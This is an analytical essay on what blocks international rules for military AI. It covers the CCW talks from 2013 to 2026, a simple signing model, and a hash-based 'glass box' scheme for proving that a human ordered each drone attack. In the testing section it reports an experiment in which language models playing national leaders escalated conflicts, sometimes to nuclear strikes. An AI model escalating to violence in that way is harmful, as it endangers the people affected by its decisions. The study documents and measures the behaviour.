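# Political Will or Technical Feasibility: What Holds Back International Governance of Military AI

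## The question and what would count as an answer

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from autonomous weapons that choose their own targets to software that advises commanders. Since 2013 governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons, but they have not agreed on a treaty. Most of the talks have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. In November 2026 the convention's 128 parties could not agree even on a mandate to negotiate a ban, as Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

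One common explanation for what holds back international governance of military AI is that nobody could check compliance with the rules, because autonomy sits in software, attacks are hard to trace and AI systems are hard to test. The other is that the leading military powers do not want limits on their own forces, whatever the state of the technology. Engineers can help to remove the first obstacle, but better sensors will not make states willing to accept limits.

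### What there is to govern, and with what

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI as any AI system that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. Most of the diplomacy concerns a narrower class, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, uses nearly the same definition of these weapons, as does the Pentagon.

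Despite the similar wording, diplomats have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems. It is also unclear whether a definition should focus on the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that it should extend to the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs drones. Ukraine's battlefield system Delta, which connects around 400 types of drone, is an early form of such software, though humans still make the decisions to strike. For an outside inspector, determining whether a command network picks targets by itself is much harder than counting drones.

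Governments can limit these systems in several ways. A treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it, and it can provide for inspections. A political declaration is a public commitment without legal force. States can also agree on how existing law applies to a new weapon without changing it. Blanchard and Goussac recount that Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador, sorted proposals into these categories when he chaired the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that drafts text on autonomous weapons.

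A national directive needs no foreign consent, since one government instructs its own forces. The best known is US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers autonomous weapons from design through testing to use. It sets requirements but "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). Britain and NATO have similar policies, which The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares with the American one. Such policies can affect what armies buy, but other states have no right to inspect whether the forces obey, and the government that wrote a directive can rewrite it. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09.

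### Verification, attribution and testing

Three different jobs hide behind the word "checking".

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz use the case to show that good verification rests on a physical measurement that any trained expert can repeat.

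Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and, where AI is involved, whether a human or a machine chose the target. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, 117 Ukrainian drones struck airbases deep inside Russia. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* (2025) reports that humans picked the targets, but a drone that had locked on could finish the attack alone if jamming cut its link to the operator. It was clear which country had sent the drones, but wreckage would be unlikely to show whether a pilot or the drone's own software guided a particular hit. A rule requiring human control up to the moment of impact would depend on knowing this.

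Testing a system means measuring, before it is used, how it behaves and how often it fails. Rivera and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Fujimoto and Benz describe, put five commercial language models in the role of national leaders in simulated conflicts. The available actions ranged from trade deals to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly, and most produced a few violent or nuclear outliers. These outliers make it difficult to certify a system because a test with few runs can easily miss a rare failure. A later study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, and better reasoning did not prevent it.

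### Who holds which view

Many campaigners, and many of the diplomats who favour a treaty, believe political will is missing. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament organisation, holds that governments have understood the problem for years and lack only the will, "and perhaps the imagination", to make rules. In the Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Alexander Kmentt, head of disarmament at the Austrian foreign ministry, calls for "urgent political leadership". Blanchard and Goussac interviewed officials from every UN regional group and concluded that progress requires more will and leadership, though they also blame muddled concepts, weak procedures and lost trust.

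Others think checking is infeasible, at least for now. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, argue that AI has nothing comparable to the neutron detector, and that no method can yet show in advance, to the satisfaction of experts on all sides, that a system will not do harm. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence have raised similar doubts about verifying limits on autonomous weapons.

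A smaller group argues that political will and technical feasibility cannot be separated. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker warns that states might struggle to verify a treaty even if they agreed on its terms. But he adds that states will accept burdensome checks only if they take the danger seriously, and that they may become more willing as the danger grows. Nancy Gallagher has reasoned the same way about the nuclear test ban, and Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about arms control in general.

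### Binding constraints

Development economists have had a similar argument about poor countries, which often lack schools, credit, roads and honest courts all at once. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, proposed that reformers look for the most binding constraint, the one whose easing would do the most good, instead of working through the whole list. In their model, each distortion in the economy has a multiplier, λ, which is the direct gain in welfare from reducing that distortion slightly. A distortion's size does not determine its λ. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, but abolishing the tax may achieve almost nothing if firms there see little worth investing in and would not borrow anyway.

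In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani cite Ghana, where schooling was scarce but income per head stagnated even as the country greatly expanded schooling after 1970. They stress that one can call a constraint binding only by comparing it with the others.

For military AI, the binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would change the outcome even if the others remained. Verification of autonomous weapons may be very poor without being the binding constraint, if the governments that matter would reject even an easily verified treaty.

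The equation in *Growth Diagnostics* also has a second term, for how easing one distortion makes the others better or worse. Hausmann and colleagues advise reformers to concentrate on the direct effects because the interactions are usually too hard to work out. In arms control, however, the interactions are close to the central issue, as some simple arithmetic shows.

### A simple model

Suppose that a state signs an agreement if

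B > (1 − p)L + D.

Here B is what the state gains if both sides hold back, compared with neither doing so. p is the chance that it catches the other side's cheating in time to respond, and L is its loss if the cheating goes undetected. D is its loss from the secrets revealed by inspections of its own bases and factories. The right-hand side is the expected loss from signing. Rearranged, the condition is p > 1 − (B − D)/L.

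Take L = 40 and D = 3. The numbers are invented and only their proportions matter.

| Gain from mutual restraint (B) | Chance of catching cheating (p) that the state requires |
|---|---|
| 30 | more than 0.325 |
| 10 | more than 0.825 |
| 4 | more than 0.975 |
| 3 or less | no value is enough |

The technology is the same in every row. A government with 30 to gain will sign even if it expects to miss nearly two violations in three, whereas a government with 4 to gain wants to catch more than 39 in 40. With 3 or less to gain, the disclosed secrets cancel the benefit, so even perfect verification would not help. How much verification is enough therefore depends partly on politics. An official who says that the checks on offer are inadequate may be sincere, but the reason may be that the government has little to gain from the agreement (a low B).

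Suppose that the best available methods give p = 0.6. The expected loss from signing is 0.4 × 40 + 3, or 19. A state with B = 30 signs. A state with B = 2 refuses, and only a change of will could bring it in. A state with B = 10 also refuses, but either remedy would work, because inspectors could raise p above 0.825 or events could raise B above 19. Both obstacles meet the definition of a binding constraint in this case, so there is no point asking which of them "really" prevented the agreement, though one can still ask which would be easier to change.

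Closer inspection may also leave the state worse off. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 reduces its expected losses by 8, but the extra access could expose secrets worth more than that. Weapons of little military value avoid this problem because a treaty on them can work without inspectors. If undetected cheating would cause a loss of only 5, a gain of 6 is enough for the state to sign without any verification.

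The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes that the other side will certainly try to cheat. If the state thinks the chance of that is one half, the threshold for B = 10 drops from 0.825 to 0.65, so trust can replace some of the monitoring. The model also treats a government as a single actor, although defence ministries and legislatures often want different things. It includes only two sides. Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues' *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority enforces arms control, that states rely on reciprocity instead, and that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can get the technology and one defection tempts others to follow. The number of parties also matters in the CCW because the consensus rule lets any one of them block a decision. Finally, p covers only the detection of cheating by others, but a state that cannot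 test its own weapons properly may break a rule unintentionally.

### Signs that separate the explanations

A government's behaviour is better evidence of B than its statements, because a government that dislikes a treaty has good reason to blame verification. In a passage quoted in the forum post *What do people make of growth diagnostics*, Hausmann compares growth diagnostics to a doctor's differential diagnosis, because different constraints produce different symptoms. For arms control, there are four symptoms to look for.

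1. States refuse a rule although checking is possible. This points to a lack of will, provided that the checks would not have exposed too much else.
2. States sign a rule although checking is not possible. Verification was then not necessary for that rule, perhaps because the weapon mattered little to them. Whether they went on to keep the rule is a separate question.
3. Agreement follows a technical advance, such as a new sensor, while the politics stay much the same. This is the best evidence that feasibility was binding.
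4. Agreement follows a political change, such as a new leader or a public scare, with the technology unchanged. This points to will.

Evidence from timing needs careful interpretation because political will and technical feasibility seldom change one at a time. Governments also fund research on detection when they want an agreement, so a technical advance may itself result from political will.

Prices can also help identify the binding constraint. According to the Growth Lab, Hausmann's group at Harvard, the resource that holds back growth is usually scarce and therefore expensive, as skilled workers are where there are too few of them. By analogy, if governments lacked only a way to check compliance, they should be willing to fund research into one or give access to their own bases.

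CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a joint declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain in early 2026. Their refusal may point to a lack of political will, because weak verification is a poor reason to reject a political declaration, which has no legal force and normally comes without inspectors. Verification could still matter, since a government may fear that its rivals would sign and carry on as before while its own lawyers and generals took the text seriously.

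## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign the declaration in Spain, but they take part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. They have explained their positions to other governments there for more than a decade, and since 2024 they have had a draft text to accept, change or reject.

### From informal meetings to a draft text

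In November 2013 the parties to the CCW decided to hold an informal meeting of experts the following spring. Two more such meetings followed. The convention's Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The group's best-known early product is a list of eleven non-binding guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans stay responsible for decisions to use them.

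The next Review Conference, in December 2021, ended without a decision to negotiate. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) listed the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents of a ban. In 2023 all the parties agreed that the group would write "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. This let delegates discuss the contents of a possible treaty while disagreeing about whether there should be one. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, put forward a draft in 2024. The group met formally on this task for thirty days over three years.

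Meanwhile, support for a treaty grew. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding agreement by 2026. FIIA's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a briefing from a Finnish research institute, describes that deadline as urgent given how fast the weapons are spreading. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a joint statement by 42 states as a highlight of the expert group's September 2025 session. By August 2026, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and 66 of them were parties to the CCW.

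The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has also taken up the subject. In November 2025, 156 states in its disarmament committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. That figure overstates the demand for a treaty, since a government can vote for more discussion without wanting to accept limits.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026, and what they dropped

The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By Thursday many delegations were ready to settle. South Korea, France and Canada could accept the chair's latest draft as it stood, Switzerland called it the minimum, and Brazil warned against diluting it further, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In den Bosch had already dropped one paragraph and left its subject to future negotiations, because some delegations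 would not accept "shall", which implied treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. The United States was content with the draft's structure but wanted to correct its statements of law, and Russia asked for more "fine-tuning". The paragraphs on the role of humans went to an informal meeting that evening.

The report that the group adopted on Friday contained less. When the parties met again the following week to prepare the Review Conference, several listed what had been removed. The United Nations' machine-generated transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records their statements. Brazil regretted the loss of references to predictability, reliability and traceability. Ireland regretted the loss of ethical perspectives and of legal reviews for weapons modified after their first approval. Norway noted the removal of a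 requirement that a human authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets.

These omissions bear on technical feasibility. Testing measures predictability and reliability, and investigators need traceability to reconstruct why a weapon struck what it did and to attribute the strike to a human or a machine.

Austria blamed the removal of the passages on late changes by "a few delegations", which it did not name. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) blames those two countries. Løvold publishes with Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account fits the reservations that both delegations had voiced on the Thursday. The dispute over the words began before that week. Brazil said that every earlier version of the draft had contained them, but Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that participants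 complained in January that the words were missing.

A good deal survived. The group agreed on a "characterisation" of lethal autonomous weapons, which the American delegate said it had long been unable to do. Diplomats avoid calling it a definition, and Ireland and Colombia both attach importance to a separate declaration by the chair interpreting it, so its meaning may still be open to dispute. The report also affirms the need for control and human judgment in using the weapons, and lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

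### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In October, ahead of the November Review Conference, a group of 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol ready by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. A protocol is an additional treaty attached to the convention, and it binds only the states that accept it.

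At the start of the conference, on the Monday, Russia refused to approve the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Delegates continued in informal sessions. Løvold followed the text through the week, and the proposed wording changed as follows.

| Time | What the conference would ask the expert group to do |
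|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates understood |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

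A clear majority had backed the first version of the text. At 2 a.m. Russia was still objecting to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

Under the final decision, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that several supporters of a treaty had softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing (summarised in Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty (ABC News, *Nations at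 UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

### The reasons governments gave

Russia was the bluntest, with its delegate telling the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. Russia holds that humanitarian law already covers weapons that use AI, and that each state should decide for itself how its forces keep them under human control. The delegate added that autonomy has large advantages and can make the effects of war less harmful. In an earlier working paper cited by JURIST, Russia had also asked the group to weigh humanitarian concerns against national defence interests.

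The American delegate asked for more time at that meeting but did not reject an instrument. He said the group needed several years, more sessions, and subgroups on particular legal and technical questions, because it had not yet worked out how existing law applies or when armies should review modified weapons. He also suggested that states voluntarily tell one another how they carry out their legal duties. Stanciuc reports that in November the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

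India worried that rules might hamper legitimate research and stigmatise new technology, and said that states live in "different security realities". It also opposed any parallel set of rules outside the CCW. China, speaking for under a minute, welcomed the experts' report, supported the further development of rules and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Israel said that the CCW was the right forum and that the report did not prejudge the form of any agreement. Neither China nor Israel argued against a treaty on that occasion. In 2025, however, both had joined Russia and the United States in insisting on the word "lethal" in the characterisation, according to SIPRI's yearbook. That word could leave some autonomous weapons outside the rules.

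Governments' statements in open session can differ from their conduct in private talks. In September, Britain said it hoped for "meaningful progress". Two EU diplomats later told Politico that Britain had resisted binding rules in November, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel.

### Is existing law enough?

Nobody in Geneva disputes that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. That law already forbids attacking civilians and using weapons that nobody can direct at a military target. Russia concludes from this that new rules would add nothing.

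Most governments reply that the law was written without automated targeting in mind. Austria fears that without a common text, countries will interpret the law differently. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, complained that the September report repeats general principles and gives no operational guidance to the people who build and use the weapons. A commander told only to take precautions, for example, does not know how long a drone may search for targets without new instructions, or over how large an area.

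Brazil pointed out that the September report omits a prohibition that Brazil regards as existing law, on weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate or limit. If existing law suffices, states should be willing to restate it. The United States answers that states belong to different treaties and that a common text must not present as settled law what some of them never accepted. The United States, for instance, has not ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that contains many detailed rules on protecting civilians. This answer is fair, but it weakens the claim that existing law is enough, because it implies that the law differs between states.

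The argument about civilian harm deserves more attention than campaigners usually give it. Software does not panic or take revenge, and a weapon that recognises its target might hit fewer bystanders than an artillery shell. If so, a broad ban could lead to more deaths. But most supporters of a treaty want what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, so the more precise systems could remain legal. An autonomous weapon also spares civilians only if it behaves as its makers expect, which is a reason to keep predictability and reliability in the text. Russia's objection is stronger against the ICRC's proposal to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people. That ban would cover even a system that could be shown to make fewer mistakes than soldiers do, though Russia's delegate offered no evidence in September that such a system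 exists.

The ICRC's delegate responded to the American request for time by declaring the old mandate "finished, concluded, finalised and done", then adding eight more synonyms. Norway replied that negotiators could settle the open questions during the negotiations, with technical experts on hand, as they had when the CCW addressed explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s.

### The missing argument

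Verification hardly came up at the preparatory meeting on autonomous weapons in September 2026. Twenty-six states spoke, but none of the five governments whose reasons matter most here (the United States, Russia, India, China and Israel) mentioned it, even as a difficulty. Fifteen delegations had given their first reactions to the chair's draft the Thursday before, and none of them raised it either.

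Only France used the word "verification", when it listed "verification measures" among the contents of the experts' report. This was probably a mistranslation, since the French delegate's words reached the transcript through an interpreter and then speech recognition, and the French *contrôle* can mean either checking or control. In den Bosch's summary of the agreed elements includes no inspections, declarations of weapons or other means for one state to check on another. The United States came closest to proposing verification with its idea of voluntary exchanges, which its delegate described as a measure to build confidence and transparency.

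Silence about verification does not prove that political will is the only obstacle, because it can have other causes. A government that denies the need for any rule has no reason to discuss how to verify compliance. None of the CCW's existing protocols provides for inspections, so diplomats in this forum may not think to ask for them. Fear of cheating can also influence a government's decision without being mentioned in its speeches. BTW Media reported after the summit in Spain that Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called limits on military AI a "prisoner's dilemma", in which states like the idea of restraint but fear that their adversaries will not follow the same rules. India's remark about security realities may be a polite way of expressing the same fear.

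The model in the previous section may help tell the two explanations apart. Take L = 40 again, and suppose that a state's own intelligence services would catch cheating with probability p = 0.6. A treaty without inspectors reveals no secrets, so D = 0 and the expected loss from signing is 16. A state that gains 10 from mutual restraint and a state that gains 2 would both refuse, so their votes would look the same. If inspections raised p to 0.85 and D to 3, the expected loss would fall to 9. Only the first state would then gain by signing, so only it has a reason to ask for inspections, or at least for research into them.

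None of the objectors asked for inspections in September. If they didn't ask because they thought inspecting software was hopeless, it is odd that they didn't say so, since the difficulty of verification is the most respectable objection available to a government that dislikes a treaty.

Their conduct also suggests a lack of political will. Russia refused to negotiate, even though agreeing would have exposed none of its secrets and the consensus rule would have let it block any treaty that lacked adequate checks. It may have feared that a finished draft would gain momentum or move to a forum where it had no veto, but a government with that fear does not want the treaty. Fear of cheating also does little to explain the objections to traceability, because investigators would need records of why a weapon fired to expose a cheat. A state might still oppose a traceability rule if it expected to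 keep honest records while its rivals falsified theirs.

The most useful evidence on the United States comes from the UN General Assembly. In 2025 the Assembly authorised a three-day meeting on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, but it voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, and warned against an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. A three-day meeting needs no verification, and the methods for inspecting AI had changed little within the year, but the US administration had changed. In October 2026, a month before the Review Conference, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

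The evidence is therefore strong for Russia, fairly strong for the United States under its present government, and mixed for India. China and Israel said too little in September for anyone to infer their reasons, although Israel's vote in the General Assembly and the diplomats' account of November suggest that Israel does not want binding rules.

### Common ground

Misunderstanding between governments may be another obstacle. Blanchard and Goussac's interviews with officials for SIPRI (2025) found more common ground than the public debate shows. Their study also suggests that states are missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames a "ban or bust" framing, which makes anything short of a full prohibition look like failure. According to the essay,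 states may agree on more than they realise, or their real positions may vary so much that a common way forward is harder to find than it seemed.

In September 2026, after more than ten years, the group agreed on a characterisation of autonomous weapons and on the need for human judgment. Italy spoke of "growing political will", and the agreement supported the hopeful reading. But at the November conference two months later, Russia would not accept the verb "negotiate", and no treaty mandate followed. If conceptual confusion had been the main obstacle, the conference should have gone better. This is limited evidence, because the experts reached agreement partly by leaving out the most contentious issues, and states accepted the result knowing that it was not binding.

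### The consensus rule

The CCW's procedure may itself be the binding constraint. The 66 parties that Stop Killer Robots counted in August were already a majority of the CCW's 128 parties. By the middle of the November conference, the campaign had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If the conference had decided by majority vote, it would very probably have adopted a mandate to negotiate.

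Consensus also lets a single government stop a meeting from taking place in the normal way. In November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the parties restricted observers, and the annual meeting had to go ahead informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). According to the United Nations transcript, Russia accepted the rules at the opening of the experts' final session in August 2026 on the condition that non-governmental participants did not "politicise" the work or accuse any state party, and its consent would lapse if they did. The dispute over the agenda in November followed the same pattern.

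A veto hides the preferences of states that do not need to use it. While Russia was objecting, the United States, Britain, Turkey and others could let it take most of the blame, and nobody knows how many of them would have blocked a mandate alone. We therefore cannot safely assume that there would have been a treaty if Russia had changed its position.

Agreement is possible under the consensus rule. The CCW adopted a legally binding protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, when the major military powers were willing to have one. The rule lets a few reluctant governments block an agreement for everyone, but it does not cause their reluctance.

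Whether the consensus rule is the binding constraint depends on the goal. Without it, states would probably have a treaty text within a few years. But no procedure can make the United States or Russia join a treaty, so a majority vote would not by itself limit their forces. It might also drive them out of the talks. Japan and South Korea both value the CCW because the major military states take part, and those states do so partly because nobody can outvote them.

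### Ways round it

Article 8 of the CCW offers a partial way around a veto. Any party may propose an additional protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference to consider it. Treaty supporters may already have that majority. In September, Panama suggested exploring this option and referred to a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore that describes it. But the article requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so objectors could claim a veto there too. Supporters could dispute that reading because the article does not use the word "consensus", but they would have to win that procedural dispute before they could discuss weapons.

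The General Assembly is a simpler route because it can open treaty negotiations by vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Like-minded states could also negotiate on their own, as they did over landmines in the 1990s.

So far, states have been reluctant to move the talks out of Geneva. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive, and even some supporters of a treaty want to stay. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September that spreading the subject over several forums would deepen divisions. Singapore argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out. The Philippines objected to treating the matter as one for the great military powers, since it concerns every country. Singapore and the Philippines each have a point. A treaty among willing states would not limit the largest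 arsenals, but it could still restrain its own members and make the weapons less acceptable.

The supporters' patience also shows the limits of their own political will. They have had a majority among the CCW's parties since at least August 2026 but chose to accept a weaker mandate within the convention. That mandate now gives them a reason to wait until 2028, because a government that opened a rival process earlier would be abandoning talks it had just agreed to hold. Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty will have to leave anyway. Brazil, one of the seven countries that led the push in November, had told the preparatory meeting that the CCW offered the best path to meaningful rules but could not postpone the objective indefinitely.

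## Proving after the fact that a human ordered an attack

The governments that resisted a treaty in Geneva hardly mentioned verification, although it would have given them a strong technical objection. The same armed drone can attack under remote control or on its own, depending on its software. An inspector can't tell which by looking at the drone from outside. Even if the owner lets the inspector read the software, the owner can change it the next day.

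Altmann (2024) accepts in *Verification Is Possible* that it is practically impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself. But he argues that a treaty body could check afterwards whether a human had ordered a particular attack, using a method that he and fellow physicist Mark Gubrud proposed in 2013. He concludes that the main problem is political will.

### The software objection

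Inspectors could verify a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles fairly easily, because these have no cockpit and their bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, since around 40 countries already own armed drones. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would leave remotely controlled drones in service. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that making some of these fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a switch in the software. Inspectors might not be able to tell from the code whether a drone can operate autonomously. Gubrud (2014) pointed out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that even well-documented software can be hard to interpret, and that an owner may deliberately obscure or encrypt it.

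In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". Foreign inspectors would need access to the code at short notice, and the commission expected states to refuse because this would endanger the security of their weapons. In the simple model, the only way to raise p, the chance of catching cheating, would also raise D, the loss from disclosed secrets. Turkey has voiced this worry in Geneva. According to a United Nations transcript, it told the expert group that nobody should read the group's final report as requiring states to share source code.

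American officials have since given other reasons for opposing a treaty. In 2023 a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate because states still disagreed on the basics. The same article described an American fear that a treaty would hamper the countries that complied, which implies that others would not. By March 2026 American officials were objecting that existing law suffices, according to Reuters (2026). The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes how American delegates that month resisted fixed standards of human control that could constrain military operations. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon does have to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, but the reports go to congressional committees and not to other governments.

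Fujimoto and Benz's more recent doubts are about predicting whether a system will do harm. A treaty body that only wants to know whether a human ordered a past attack has an easier task, because it does not have to predict anything.

Some researchers still hope to inspect software, but less of it. CSET's *AI Verification*, from a Georgetown University research centre, proposes that inspectors examine only the parts of a system that control the use of force. They would also look for AI chips and trace what the chips can command. To detect later changes, they would keep a digital fingerprint of the approved code, and a monitor could pick up the radiation the electronics emit as the code runs. This approach reduces the disclosure problem. But armies update their software often, and every legitimate update would change the fingerprint and require a new inspection. CSET says the methods need more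 research before anyone can judge whether they would work.

### How the sealed records would work

Gubrud and Altmann propose a treaty that would require a responsible person to select each target and order each attack. States would have to show that this had happened.

Each state would register its remotely operated weapons with a treaty organisation and fit a recorder to every weapon and control station. During an attack, the control station would save what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. Both the operator and the commander would need physical keys to use the weapon. The state would keep this record, and the treaty organisation would not see it at the time of the attack.

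Instead, the recorder would compute a hash of the record and store the hash with the time of the command. A hash is a short code that a standard formula derives from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open to all parties.

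The glass box on the weapon would detect the shot, note the time and store a hash of the weapon's own data. It would also receive the control station's code over the radio link, which would show that the two were in contact. Inspectors would collect the codes on periodic visits, or the state would transmit them through a secure channel. Months later, when the information no longer mattered to the fighting, the organisation would ask for some of the original records, at random or because an attack looked suspicious. It would hash those records and compare the results with the codes it already held.

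Here is an attack with invented times.

| Time | Event | What the glass boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:05 | Two vehicles appear on the operator's screen | Nothing yet |
| 14:03:22 | The operator orders a missile strike on one of them | Code A, with the time 14:03:22 |
| 14:03:24 | The drone fires | Code B, with the time 14:03:24 |
| 14:03:26 | The control station's code reaches the drone | A copy of code A on the drone |

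Inspectors collect the codes in June, and in January the organisation asks for the records. Suppose the missile hit a family, and the army has since replaced the blurred picture the operator saw with a clearer one that seems to show soldiers. The altered record no longer produces code A. If the drone chose the target itself and the operator pressed the button afterwards, at 14:03:31, to hide this, code A carries a later time than the shot. If the drone was out of contact, it holds no copy of code A. And if the army invents a whole record in December, none of the codes collected in June will match it.

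The organisation could check the order of the times, and whether any code is missing, for every attack without seeing any records. Checking the order requires accurate clocks. If the drone's clock ran three seconds slow, the honest attack in the table would look like a violation, because the shot would appear to come at 14:03:21, one second before the order.

### Trust in the equipment

States may distrust one another's hash functions. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes how Russia and the United States could each apply a different one to the same data. The combined result stays secure as long as at least one of the two functions does.

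The glass boxes are a harder problem. The host country must be sure that the boxes are not being used to spy on it, and the inspectors must be sure that the host has not tampered with them. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), this kind of authentication "remains an open problem in arms control", even though nuclear inspectors have worked on it for years with fairly simple radiation counters. A glass box on a drone would always be in the possession of the army it is meant to check, and would also have to survive combat.

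### Staged operators

A hash proves that nobody has changed a record since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was true when it was sealed.

Suppose an army connects its control station to a program that issues the commands while the operator's chair is empty. The codes and times would look right, and only a request for the full record would show that no one was there. If the organisation requests a random share f of all records, its chance of catching at least one of n such attacks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When it checks 1% of records, it has about a 10% chance of catching an army that makes ten forbidden attacks, and a 95% chance if the army makes 300. In the earlier model, a state with a gain of 10 from mutual restraint wanted a chance above 82.5% of catching the other side. Checking 1% of records would provide this only after 174 forbidden attacks, while checking 20% would provide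 it after eight. Random checks would therefore catch an army that cheated routinely but would probably miss one that reserved autonomy for a few important attacks.

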